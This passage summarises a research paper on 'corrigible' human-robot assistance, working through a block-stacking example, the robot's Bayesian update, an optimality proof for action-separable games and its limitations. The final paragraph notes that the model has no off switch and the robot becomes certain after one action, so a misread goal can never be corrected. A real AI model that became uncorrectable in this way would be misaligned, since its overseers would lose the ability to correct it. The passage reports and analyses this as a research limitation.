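*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (July 2026) uses "corrigible" in a different sense, to mean that a person can steer a robot to any goal, whatever the robot believed at the start. In the paper's example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The human wants either a "side" shape, with both new blocks at the side, or a "mixed" shape, with one at the side and one on top.

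Suppose the robot assumes that the human acts as if she were alone. Someone who wants the side shape must put her block at the side, while someone who wants the mixed shape could start with either position. Seeing a block at the side therefore doubles the odds of the side shape. If the robot began with a probability b for that shape, the new probability is:

2b ÷ (1 + b)

If b is below one third, the result is still below one half, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the mixed shape. If the human starts on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side and also completes the mixed shape, so she has no way to get the shape she wants.

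The proposed robot assumes that the person chooses her action to inform it. If she wanted the mixed shape, she would put her block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean she wants the side shape. The paper proves that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result in "action-separable" games, where each goal has its own action that identifies it without losing any reward. The computation time grows only in proportion to the number of goals and the number of actions each player has.

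The proof assumes that both players are perfectly rational and that the true goal is on the robot's list. It doesn't cover games in which the best action fits several goals. The human must also signal in the way the robot expects. If she wants the mixed shape but chooses her first position at random, she gets the wrong shape half the time.

The model has no off switch, and under the theorem's assumptions the robot becomes completely certain of the human's values after one action. If it has misread them, no later evidence can change its belief under Bayes' rule.
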